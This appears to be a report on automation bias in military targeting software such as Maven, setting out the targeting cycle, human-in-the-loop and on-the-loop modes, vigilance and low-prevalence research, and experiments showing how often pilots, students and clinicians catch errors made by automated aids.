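# Automation bias in military targeting: whether human operators can supervise machine decisions

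## What a human supervisor of a targeting system is asked to do

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, often in place of one's own checking. Armed forces use software to find, rank and sometimes engage targets, and they usually say that a human makes the final decision or can stop the software. Palantir, the American company behind the Pentagon's main targeting software, says that the software takes no decisions on lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon prelomio*, tportal's Croatian account of a March 2026 Reuters story. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics doubted that those people have time to do this (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Human control is a safeguard only to the extent that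 the human can catch the machine's errors, which depends first on what the human gets to see and decide.

### One nomination, from sensor to attack

The targeting cycle is the sequence in which a force finds, identifies, approves, attacks and assesses a target. NATO's definition of a target includes areas, structures, objects, people and groups of people, which the United States considers too broad. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the cycle into six phases: the commander sets objectives; staff develop and prioritise targets; they work out which weapons or other means would have the intended effect; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the attack; and analysts assess the result. The phases overlap and repeat. When a target appears at short notice, staff run the same checks in less time, some of them in parallel.

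In an invented case, Maven Smart System labels a long vehicle parked under trees at the edge of a village as a missile launcher. The software puts many intelligence feeds on one map for American commands and some NATO allies. Terrill (2026) reported in October, in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, that the Marine Corps had opened it to all its commands. Much of what outsiders know about how it works comes from company documents, official demonstrations and interviews. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), collects them. These sources show how the system is meant to work, which may differ from how a tired crew uses it.

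A drone films a vehicle, quite possibly with nobody watching. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than trained analysts could view, and some footage was never seen. By 2024 the Maven installation at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A computer-vision model, which is software trained to recognise objects in images, picks out the vehicle, and a yellow box with a label appears on an analyst's screen. The analyst is the first human to act, and confirms or corrects the label, a step that CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. The picture and label arrive together, so the analyst never judges the vehicle without knowing how the model has labelled it.

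If the label stands, the vehicle can become a nomination, which is a proposal by a machine or an analyst to treat a person or object as a target. It then competes with other nominations. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example (also invented) of software that combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images and civilians' social-media posts into a ranked target list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. A targeting analyst picks from the list and can question any entry, but cannot see the candidates that were left off. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that such a system shapes the choice before the human is involved. Any staff process does this too, since human analysts also give their commander a short list, but the commander could at least ask them who had looked at the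 picture.

Staff then develop the target, which means gathering enough about its function and location to justify an attack. Two checks follow, which the US Air Force calls vetting and validation. In vetting, national intelligence agencies verify the intelligence and analysis behind the target. In validation, staff ask whether the target still plays a part in the enemy system it belongs to and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. Validation continues until the attack takes place or someone drops the target. Vetting tests most directly whether the vehicle really is a launcher. The agencies could not cope with vetting every target, so American commanders request it only for targets that they think carry a high risk of mistaken identity or that may also have civilian uses. The agencies' answer does not bind the commanders. If the targeting system gives a wrong label a high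 confidence score, commanders may well not see the target as one that needs vetting.

The next step is to choose a weapon. Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other means of attack, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Someone also estimates the collateral damage. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for new options that use only what is already in the area. The software offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised damage estimate, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra danger to civilians against the risk that the target escapes. They are exercising real judgment on a hard question, but they take the target's label as given. The estimate covers what the blast would do to nearby houses, so it can be accurate even if the vehicle is actually a lorry. A lawyer can question the target's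 identity, but only by going back to the evidence behind the label.

The prioritised list goes to the commander, who approves, rejects or changes it, normally based on a summary. Orders then go to a unit, whose planners are supposed to recheck coordinates and other data before a pilot fires. This last step can be a single act. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, relays a Palantir representative's example in which the software sends a message over a military data link to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile.

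At least five people have now handled this nomination, but they don't all check the same thing. The analyst at the start decides whether there is a launcher, while the lawyer and the commander mostly decide whether attacking it is lawful and worthwhile. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, which is consistent with most questions being settled before the commander sees the nomination. The steps are also moving closer together. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that work once spread over eight or nine systems now happens in one. In a demonstration, he moved a detection into the targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click", which drew a hostile commentary from Truthdig, *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*. The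 demonstration doesn't show how long an analyst looks before clicking, but it does show that the software itself imposes little delay.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Maven is decision-support software, which analyses data and makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a human. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships, does this in its Auto-Special mode, firing at any threat that meets preset parameters, though a human can halt the engagement. A table in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) sets out this and the other Aegis modes, along with those of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based counterpart.

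Patriot can operate with a human either in the loop or on the loop. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and prioritises threats, but an operator must order each engagement, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the operator stops it in time, which puts the human on the loop. A distracted operator lets an incoming missile through in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the same lapse lets Patriot fire, perhaps at a friendly aircraft.

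These categories describe only who has to act for an attack to go ahead, not how well that person can judge it, so they are not a scale of safety with decision support at the safe end. Policy nonetheless tends to treat decision support as safer, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover it. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement, and that the human may become a "rubber stamp". In this report, nominal supervision means that a human formally approves attacks or may veto them but has little chance of catching an error. Under nominal supervision, a decision-support system would attack much the same targets as an autonomous weapon built on the same software, with a slight delay.

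### Following and rejecting the machine

In the earlier example of the analyst and the yellow box, the vehicle may be a missile launcher or something else, such as a lorry carrying pipes, and the analyst can follow the label or reject it.

| | Analyst follows the label "missile launcher" | Analyst rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right:** the vehicle is a launcher | Correct acceptance. The launcher goes forward as a nomination. | Wrong rejection. The launcher drops out and may fire later. |
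| **Label wrong:** the vehicle is a lorry | Commission error. The lorry goes forward as a launcher. | Error caught. The nomination stops here. |

A commission error is acting on a wrong machine recommendation, and an omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The table has no cell for omission errors because there is no label to follow. An analyst who has come to look only at yellow boxes makes this error by passing over a real launcher that has no box. The same error occurs if the software fails to flag a school beside the target and nobody looks for one.

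Complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate and the stakes require. Because it depends on how the analyst checks, it can occur in any cell, including the top left, where it does no visible harm. An analyst who confirms forty correct labels without studying the images is complacent despite having a perfect record.

Algorithm aversion, in the table's top-right cell, is the opposite failing, in which an operator rejects a machine's advice although it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, warn that it can do as much harm as automation bias. Their example is the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although, by the paper's account, the Aegis system had correctly identified it as civilian. Kahn's earlier brief with Probasco and Kinoshita says the crew apparently failed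 to recognise the information, which is a different mistake from distrusting it. Either way, the case shows that rejecting a correct "civilian" label can kill people, although the table could make rejection look like the cautious choice.

Calibrated reliance means following the machine's advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is not. A single decision cannot show whether an analyst's reliance is calibrated. An analyst who accepts one wrong label from a system that is nearly always right has made a commission error, but may have relied on the system as much as its accuracy justified. Bias, aversion and calibration are patterns over many decisions, and recognising them requires knowing how accurate the machine was.

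The concept of automation bias is much older than Maven. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced it in a 1996 book chapter on automated decision aids, describing it as the use of a machine's cue as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. A year later Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, writing about automation in general, distinguished "misuse", or relying on a machine too much, from "disuse", or neglecting one that would help. The distinction matters for targeting because a remedy for one can produce the other. Analysts who are told to distrust the boxes will catch more lorries mislabelled as launchers, but they will probably also reject more real launchers.

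### What would show that the human makes a difference

Armed forces can usually show that a human was present, because there is a name on the approval. It is harder to show whether that person's presence changes which attacks take place. If the attacks carried out with a reviewer were the same as those that would have happened had every nomination gone straight through, the reviewer might still serve some purpose, such as being legally responsible for the attacks, but would have caught no errors.

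The natural measure is the detection rate, the share of the machine's wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects. It needs a companion, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 nominations, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong. One reviewer studies the images, rejects 30 of the wrong nominations and keeps all the right ones. Another rejects three in ten at random without looking. Both have a detection rate of 30 per cent, and both let 70 wrong nominations through. But the second has also thrown away 270 real targets, and one in ten of the nominations that survive is still wrong, exactly as before the review. In general, if a share $p$ of nominations is right and the reviewer rejects wrong ones at rate $d$ and right ones at rate $f$, the wrong share of what goes forward is

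$$\frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{(1-p)(1-d)+p(1-f)}$$

and when $d = f$ this is just $1-p$, the machine's own error rate. The second reviewer changes the list of attacks, and even spares some people whom the machine had wrongly marked, but only by attacking less. Supervision in the sense that matters requires $d$ to be well above $f$: the rejections have to follow the errors.

Published figures on targeting software seldom show how well human supervisors catch its errors. The best-known figure comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–24, in which about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without a loss of analytical rigour or quality of judgment. The exercise figure is good evidence for the speed. Assessing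 the rigour would also require knowing how many wrong nominations those 20 people faced and how many they rejected, which a comparison of output and headcount doesn't show. The organisers of an experiment know which nominations are wrong because they planted the errors, but in a war it usually takes an investigation after the attack to find out.

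## Theory: why a reliable machine is hard to check

Psychologists had reasons to expect low detection rates long before armed forces had software like Maven. The best-known statement of those reasons is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. She argued that automation can make these remaining tasks harder. Much of what she wrote about monitoring and knowledge applies to targeting, but little of what she wrote about manual dexterity does, because her operators steered a physical process, whereas a targeting reviewer judges a claim about what a picture contains.

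### Checking a machine that does the job better

Organisations often automate a decision because a computer makes it better than a person would, then assign a person to check the computer. Bainbridge points out that if engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a human and weigh more factors, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the computer replaced human judgement because that judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what standard the operator should use, and Bainbridge calls the job "an impossible task".

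Bainbridge's argument is too strong for targeting. American forces wanted software to spot vehicles because they had more drone video than analysts could watch, which doesn't imply that the analysts were bad at recognising a launcher. Finding one vehicle in a thousand hours of footage is slow, but checking one picture of it can be quick, so a human can usefully check a machine that does far more of this work than the human could. The argument is stronger when software infers from phone records and contacts that a man belongs to an armed group. No analyst can redo that inference in a few minutes, and there may be no picture that would settle it.

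Bainbridge concludes that if a human must check the details of a machine's decisions, the machine has to decide by methods and at a speed that the human can follow, even where another design would work better. The buyer then loses some of the machine's benefit. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Advocates of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that someone has to verify the machine's output because a false alarm would be so dangerous, and that verification may use up the minutes gained. Their argument is sound but incomplete, because they don't estimate how long verification would take and therefore how much time would be left.

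### Attention during a watch and over months

Interest in how long people can keep watching grew out of the Second World War, when radar operators performed worse the longer they watched. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the laboratory research back to Norman Mackworth, who reported in 1948 that people watching for occasional brief signals missed more of them after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or being told how they were performing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. In some tasks, though, follow-up research found a decline after as little as five minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

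The decline is among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that researchers still disagree about its cause. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick signals out of noise, separates two possibilities. The watcher may have become worse at telling signals from noise (a loss of sensitivity), or may now want more evidence before reporting a signal (a stricter criterion). Klein and Feltmate add that the watcher may have stopped paying attention, which is hard to distinguish from the other two in the data. The cause matters to a commander who wants to fix the problem, because a new reporting rule might help a crew that has grown reluctant to report doubtful signals but won't help one that has stopped paying attention.

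Vigilance research fits the supervisor on the loop, who may wait for hours while nothing happens. An analyst with a queue of yellow boxes has too much to do, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, fits her case better. They found that complacency arises when an operator has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The analyst has messages to answer and a commander who wants an update, so she pays less attention to labels that seem reliable. Because the machine is nearly always right, skipping a check usually has no visible consequence, which gives her another reason to skip the next. On this account, complacency and automation bias are closely related, because an analyst who doesn't look at the evidence against a label will also tend to act on the label when it is wrong.

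Competing tasks can't fully explain automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in people with only one task, such as reading scans for cancer. Giving analysts nothing to do except review nominations would probably help, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

*The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) reports an experiment in which 110 people imagined spending four weeks on safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they could go on an excursion or make a dull drive to another village to check that the robot had fed the cat. Trust rose quickly, and participants checked less often as the robot kept succeeding. In the fourth week it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if the participant had gone on excursions on all three. The cat was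 imaginary, so the experiment is weak evidence of how carefully a soldier would check. But it isolates a mechanism that doesn't depend on fatigue or overload: each check meant giving up an excursion, and for three weeks checking brought no benefit.

Some of that growing trust is reasonable, because a run of successes is evidence of reliability, though weaker evidence than it seems. An analyst who has carefully checked forty labels in a row and found them all correct can conclude, at the 95 per cent confidence level, only that the machine's error rate is below about 7 per cent. She learns nothing about the error rate from labels she approved without looking.

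### Rare errors

A reliable machine's errors are also hard to catch because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first tested the effect of rarity on visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when they cut the share of displays containing the item people were looking for from 50 to 1 per cent, misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent. For someone who reviews nominations, the rare item is a wrong label. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that earlier studies attribute the extra misses mainly to a stricter criterion for reporting that the item is present, with little loss of sensitivity. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices.

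A stricter criterion need not be a mistake. Let $e$ be the share of nominations that are wrong, and let $K$ be how many times worse it is to approve a wrong nomination than to reject a right one. A reviewer who wants to do the least harm should reject a nomination only if what she sees is more probable under a wrong label than under a right one by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1-e}{eK}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad ($K=1$), that factor is 19 when 5 per cent of nominations are wrong and 199 when 0.5 per cent are. So when errors become ten times rarer, the reviewer should want about ten times as much evidence before rejecting a nomination, and she will miss a larger share of the errors that remain. A high $K$ reduces the evidence she needs: at $K=10$ the factors are 1.9 and 19.9. She is biased only if she demands more evidence than this.

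The laboratory effect may not carry over to targeting, because it depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. After being told many times that they were correct to report nothing, people apparently learn that what they are looking for is rare. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and widened the rare category to include doubtful cases. Judging one label at a time is more like those tasks than like searching a cluttered display, and reviewers in a war seldom learn how a nomination turned out. They might therefore be less prone to the effect than airport screeners. But feedback seems to work by changing how often people expect to find something, and reviewers can get that expectation elsewhere, for example from a briefing that the software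 is 99.5 per cent accurate.

### Skill and responsibility

Even an attentive reviewer has to know what an error looks like. Bainbridge writes that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Classroom instruction without practice doesn't replace it. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have. An analyst who spent years on raw drone video may see at once that a vehicle's wheels are wrong for a launcher, but a recruit who has only ever seen labelled vehicles has mostly practised agreeing with the labels. Recruits still look at pictures, so they will learn something, but how much less they learn would have to be measured. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems,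 which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training the human, though a budget office would probably cut that training first.

Checking can also weaken because people are less likely to take responsibility when others are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that a robot may count as one of the others, giving people someone to share the blame with, though they did not test this. Diffusion among humans is better established, and it matters for a nomination that passes through at least five people. As an invented example, if three reviewers each catch 30 per cent of wrong nominations and their misses are independent, together they catch 66 per cent. If the second and third assume that the first, the analyst, has checked properly, the total stays near 30 per cent, and it falls lower if the analyst is also relying on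 them.

Operators may also face more blame for overriding the machine than for accepting its recommendation, or the reverse. Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that an operator who overrides the machine will be held personally responsible if the override goes wrong, whereas one who accepts a harmful recommendation can blame the AI. The incentive could be reversed in a force that punishes attacks on civilians severely and forgives missed targets. The theory predicts only that reviewers will lean towards whichever decision is safer for them, which may not be the one the evidence about the vehicle supports.

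### When deference is rational

Following a machine can also be right. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on American aircraft carriers, who keep their hands off the control stick and let the computer fly during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. A launch is a narrow task that crews repeat constantly, and the outcome is clear within seconds, so the Navy can find out how well the computer performs. A force seldom knows as much about how well a vision model will perform on images of an unfamiliar village.

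Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, the operator follows the machine without consulting readily available evidence against it. In the strong kind, the operator knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Both kinds require that contrary evidence was available to the operator. On their view, an analyst who approves a lorry as a launcher has made a commission error but shown no bias if every available source pointed to a launcher, or if workload made checking impossible. This definition is narrower than the usual one, and it helps in choosing a remedy. Training might help an analyst who ignores a second image, but it can't help one who has no second image or no time to open it.

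What looks like the strong kind may even be sensible. Suppose the machine and the analyst each classify vehicles as launchers or lorries, with accuracies $r$ and $h$. Each is as good at one kind of vehicle as at the other, the two kinds are equally common, and the analyst's errors are independent of the machine's. When they disagree, either the machine is right and she is wrong, which has probability $r(1-h)$, or the reverse, which has probability $h(1-r)$. The chance that the machine is right in a disagreement is therefore

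$$\frac{r(1-h)}{r(1-h)+h(1-r)}$$

With invented accuracies of $r=0.95$ for the machine and $h=0.80$ for the analyst, and independent errors, the machine is right in about 83 per cent of their disagreements (0.19 divided by 0.23). An analyst who knows these figures is therefore more likely to identify the vehicle correctly if she accepts the machine's answer over her own.

The analyst may still have to refuse an attack on a vehicle when she disputes the machine's launcher label, because about 17 per cent of the disputed vehicles are lorries with people in them. Out of 1,000 vehicles, half of them launchers, the machine labels 500 as launchers and is wrong about 25. The analyst agrees with 385 of those labels, including 5 wrong ones, and disputes 115, including 20 wrong ones. Attacking the disputed vehicles as well would destroy another 95 launchers and another 20 lorries. That is worth doing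 only if attacking a lorry is less than 4.75 times as bad as sparing a launcher. A commander who thinks it is ten times as bad should want to be about 91 per cent sure before attacking, but can be only about 83 per cent sure of a disputed vehicle. The commander can often also send the drone back for another look, which is most useful when the label is disputed. So an analyst who is less accurate than the machine can still improve decisions, provided that somebody acts on her disagreement.

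The 83 per cent depends heavily on the assumption that launchers and lorries are equally common. Suppose only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher. Out of 10,000 vehicles, the same machine correctly labels 95 launchers and wrongly labels 495 lorries as launchers. The same analyst disputes the labels on 19 of those launchers and 396 of those lorries, so the machine is right in less than 5 per cent of these disputes. An analyst who knows only that the software is 95 per cent accurate can't tell whether to defer to it without knowing how common launchers are in the area the drone covers.

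The other fragile assumption is that the analyst's errors are independent of the machine's. If both work from the same picture, a load of pipes under trees may fool both. In the extreme case, she is wrong about every vehicle that the machine gets wrong, and about another 15 per cent of vehicles. Her accuracy is still 80 per cent, but her detection rate is zero, and she is wrong whenever she disagrees with the machine. With independent errors and the same accuracy, her detection rate would have been 80 per cent. A test of how well analysts identify vehicles on their own therefore can't establish how many machine errors they will catch. Seeing the label first probably makes matters worse, because people's judgements tend to stay close to an initial reference point. Amoroso and colleagues expect this tendency, called anchoring, in targeting too.

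However, an operator who sees the same picture as the machine does not always make the same mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues also describe research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. This research has uncovered errors that a person would easily avoid. An operator who sees only the machine's picture could catch such errors, perhaps more often than if human and machine errors were independent. A system's testers would have to find out how many of its errors are of this kind.

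### How many errors get through

The number of wrong nominations that a reviewer approves is

$$N \times e \times (1-d)$$

where $N$ is the number of nominations, $e$ the share of them that are wrong and $d$ the detection rate. The figures in this table are invented.

| Nominations ($N$) | Share wrong ($e$) | Wrong nominations | Detection rate ($d$) | Wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
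| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 0.2 | 40 |

From the top row to the middle one, the machine makes a tenth as many errors and the reviewer gets much worse at catching them, yet fewer errors get through. A falling detection rate is therefore not by itself an argument against better software. But the reviewer now catches one error instead of 40, so a force that still relies on her as its main safeguard is mistaken about where its safety comes from. In the bottom row, the force uses the better machine to produce ten times as many nominations, and wrong approvals rise to 40. Above 2,500 nominations, the better machine does more total harm than the worse one did at 1,000. Errors are still a smaller share of attacks than in the top row, but that doesn't reduce the number of people hit by mistake.

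The drop in detection from 0.8 to 0.2 is steeper than any in Wolfe's experiment, where detection fell from 93 to 70 per cent. Rarity alone probably wouldn't cause so steep a drop, but rarity combined with haste might. At ten minutes each, 1,000 nominations take 167 hours to review, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, roughly the time that one source reported for Gaza, they take 5.6 hours, less than one shift for a single reviewer. A force could staff the 21 shifts, or 208 if the list grows to 10,000, but this would use up much of the labour that the software saved. A check thorough enough to be independent may amount to doing the job twice. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

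Time is tighter with a human on the loop. Suppose that eight weapons report at the same moment that each has chosen a target and will attack in 40 seconds unless the operator objects. If she checks them in turn for ten seconds each, she can check only four in time, and if she needs a few seconds to send a veto, the fourth check ends too late as well. Even if she never misjudged a picture, she could not be expected to stop more than half of the wrong attacks. She could begin with the most doubtful targets, but she would have to rely on the machine to identify them. With a human in the loop, the four weapons she hadn't reached would wait for her approval.

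Ten seconds may also be too short for an operator to understand what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and that someone who has to act at once can use only minimal information. She saw no role for a human in handling failures that develop within seconds. Such failures need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

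### Five conditions for effective supervision

These mechanisms imply that a supervisor needs enough time, information independent of the machine, the skill to recognise an error, the authority and incentive to refuse, and feedback on past errors. The conditions don't substitute well for one another, since an extra hour with the same misleading picture helps little. Not all of them are needed to catch an obvious error, such as a school bus labelled as a tank. An experiment could test whether each condition matters by planting wrong nominations among right ones and varying that condition while holding the others fixed. It would also have to count rejections of right nominations, since supervisors who simply rejected more nominations would also catch more of the wrong ones.

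Time matters if reviewers given 10 minutes per nomination catch more of the planted errors than reviewers given 20 seconds, without rejecting more correct nominations. If reviewers given 10 minutes use only 30 seconds, or use all 10 minutes and catch no more errors, something other than lack of time is limiting them.

An experimenter could test whether independent information helps by giving some reviewers a source that the software never used, such as a report from someone near the road. The test should focus on errors that look correct in the software's own data, because a reviewer who has only those data can do little more than guess. Asking reviewers to write down what they see before the software's label appears is a weaker test, because it keeps the label from influencing them but gives them no new information.

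Researchers can test whether skill matters by comparing how well operators catch machine errors with how well the same operators perform on unlabelled pictures. If those who do best on unlabelled pictures also catch the most machine errors, skill matters. If their errors largely coincide with the machine's, the link will be weak, and training should concentrate on the mistakes the machine makes. Loss of skill would lower operators' unaided scores over a year of work with the system.

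A reviewer may also recognise that a nomination is wrong and approve it anyway. An experimenter can't detect this from the official record, and would need to collect each reviewer's private judgement, with no consequences attached, alongside the formal decision. If reviewers approve nominations they privately doubt, and do so less often once their unit stops rewarding approvals, the problem lies in the incentives, and better pictures or longer training would do little to fix it.

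Feedback is the condition on which theory is least settled. It kept Mackworth's watchers alert, and Bainbridge thought operators could not build up knowledge without it, but in the search experiments steady reassurance made people miss more targets. The content of feedback presumably matters more than its frequency. Feedback helps supervision if reviewers who learn how past nominations turned out, including the wrong ones they approved, later tell right nominations from wrong ones better than reviewers who don't. In a war, somebody would have to find out after the attack what the target actually was and tell the analyst who confirmed the label.

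## Experiments with pilots, clinicians and other civilian operators

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have planted errors in automated aids and counted how often operators, mostly students, pilots and doctors, caught them. The experiments involved no weapons, but the task resembled that of a military analyst reviewing a queue of objects flagged by software, because the operators received an answer from a machine and could check it against other evidence.

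### Steady machines

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a desktop computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

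The constant condition included both a steadily poor routine and a steadily good one, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of steadiness, not whether a better machine gets worse supervision. People seem to keep checking a machine when its performance visibly changes. A medical review, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, does link reliability to worse supervision. It says clinicians are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. It also warns that a usually reliable system may meet data unlike its training data and go on giving confident answers that a busy clinician doesn't question. A vision model could fail in this way if a force moved it from desert to forest, because nothing on the analyst's screen would show that its reliability had changed.

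### The same events with and without an aid

Someone who misses an event that a machine failed to announce might have missed it without the machine too. To account for this, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave the same events to people with and without an aid, in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

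Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, which is a detection rate of 35 per cent even though the correct answer was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Lack of time doesn't explain the misses. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds, yet the unaided students responded to 97 per cent of the unannounced events. (Skitka's discussion says that the aided students responded to 65 per cent of these. Her own average implies 59 per cent, and her overall scores add up only with that figure.)

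The aid nevertheless improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 that it got wrong. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the others. Of the 94 instructions that the aid gave, 6 (6.4 per cent) were wrong. Of the instructions that students carried out, about 4.5 per cent were wrong, so their supervision reduced the aid's error rate by less than a third.

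The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they thought that it announced about 81 per cent of events and that about 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94 per cent. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so an operator saying that she distrusts the software is poor evidence that she checks it.

Students who felt that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility followed more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. This fits the suggestion that people share responsibility with a machine as they do with colleagues, but the 39 questionnaires were completed after the task, so they can't show whether the feeling or the behaviour came first. The report's table implies that students who thought the aid had a higher error rate made fewer mistakes themselves, but according to its discussion they made more.

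Skitka then tested whether a second person would help by assigning 144 students to work alone or in pairs with a similar aid. In each pair, one student flew and the other helped to monitor while doing multiplication problems. Across both groups, crews followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and having a second person made no significant difference. If two students each independently caught 46 per cent of errors, together they should catch about 71 per cent. With 48 crews of each kind, a small benefit could have gone undetected, but probably not one that large. The co-pilots were busy and couldn't press the buttons, so the result applies best to a second reviewer who has other work and relies on the first to act.

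### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

Students in laboratory experiments have little training and nothing at stake. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) instead reported a test of 25 airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The pilots flew simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed, and once it falsely reported an engine fire. They could have checked five other indicators of fire, but virtually all of them shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

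When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to remember cues that would have accompanied a real fire but had not been there. Such false memories could also mislead anyone who reviews an attack. An analyst may sincerely recall seeing a launch tube on the lorry when she saw only the label and a long shape. A record of which images she opened is much stronger evidence of what she checked than her own account.

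A single false alarm is a small test and doesn't show how pilots would have handled a long series of doubtful warnings. But the result counts against the idea that professional training is enough to make people look for a second source. Parasuraman and Manzey, whose 2010 review also covered later experiments, likewise concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

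### Doctors and medical students

There is more evidence from medicine than from aviation, and medical tasks are closer to targeting. Like a targeting analyst, a radiologist judges what an image shows, often with no instrument reading to check that judgment against.

In a 2012 review of the medical evidence, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled a few comparable studies and found that wrong advice from a decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent, compared with having no system. That is a relative increase, so its practical importance depends on how often clinicians err without the system. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes automation bias as quite common in experiments and in practice, and says that remedies can reduce it but can't reliably remove it.

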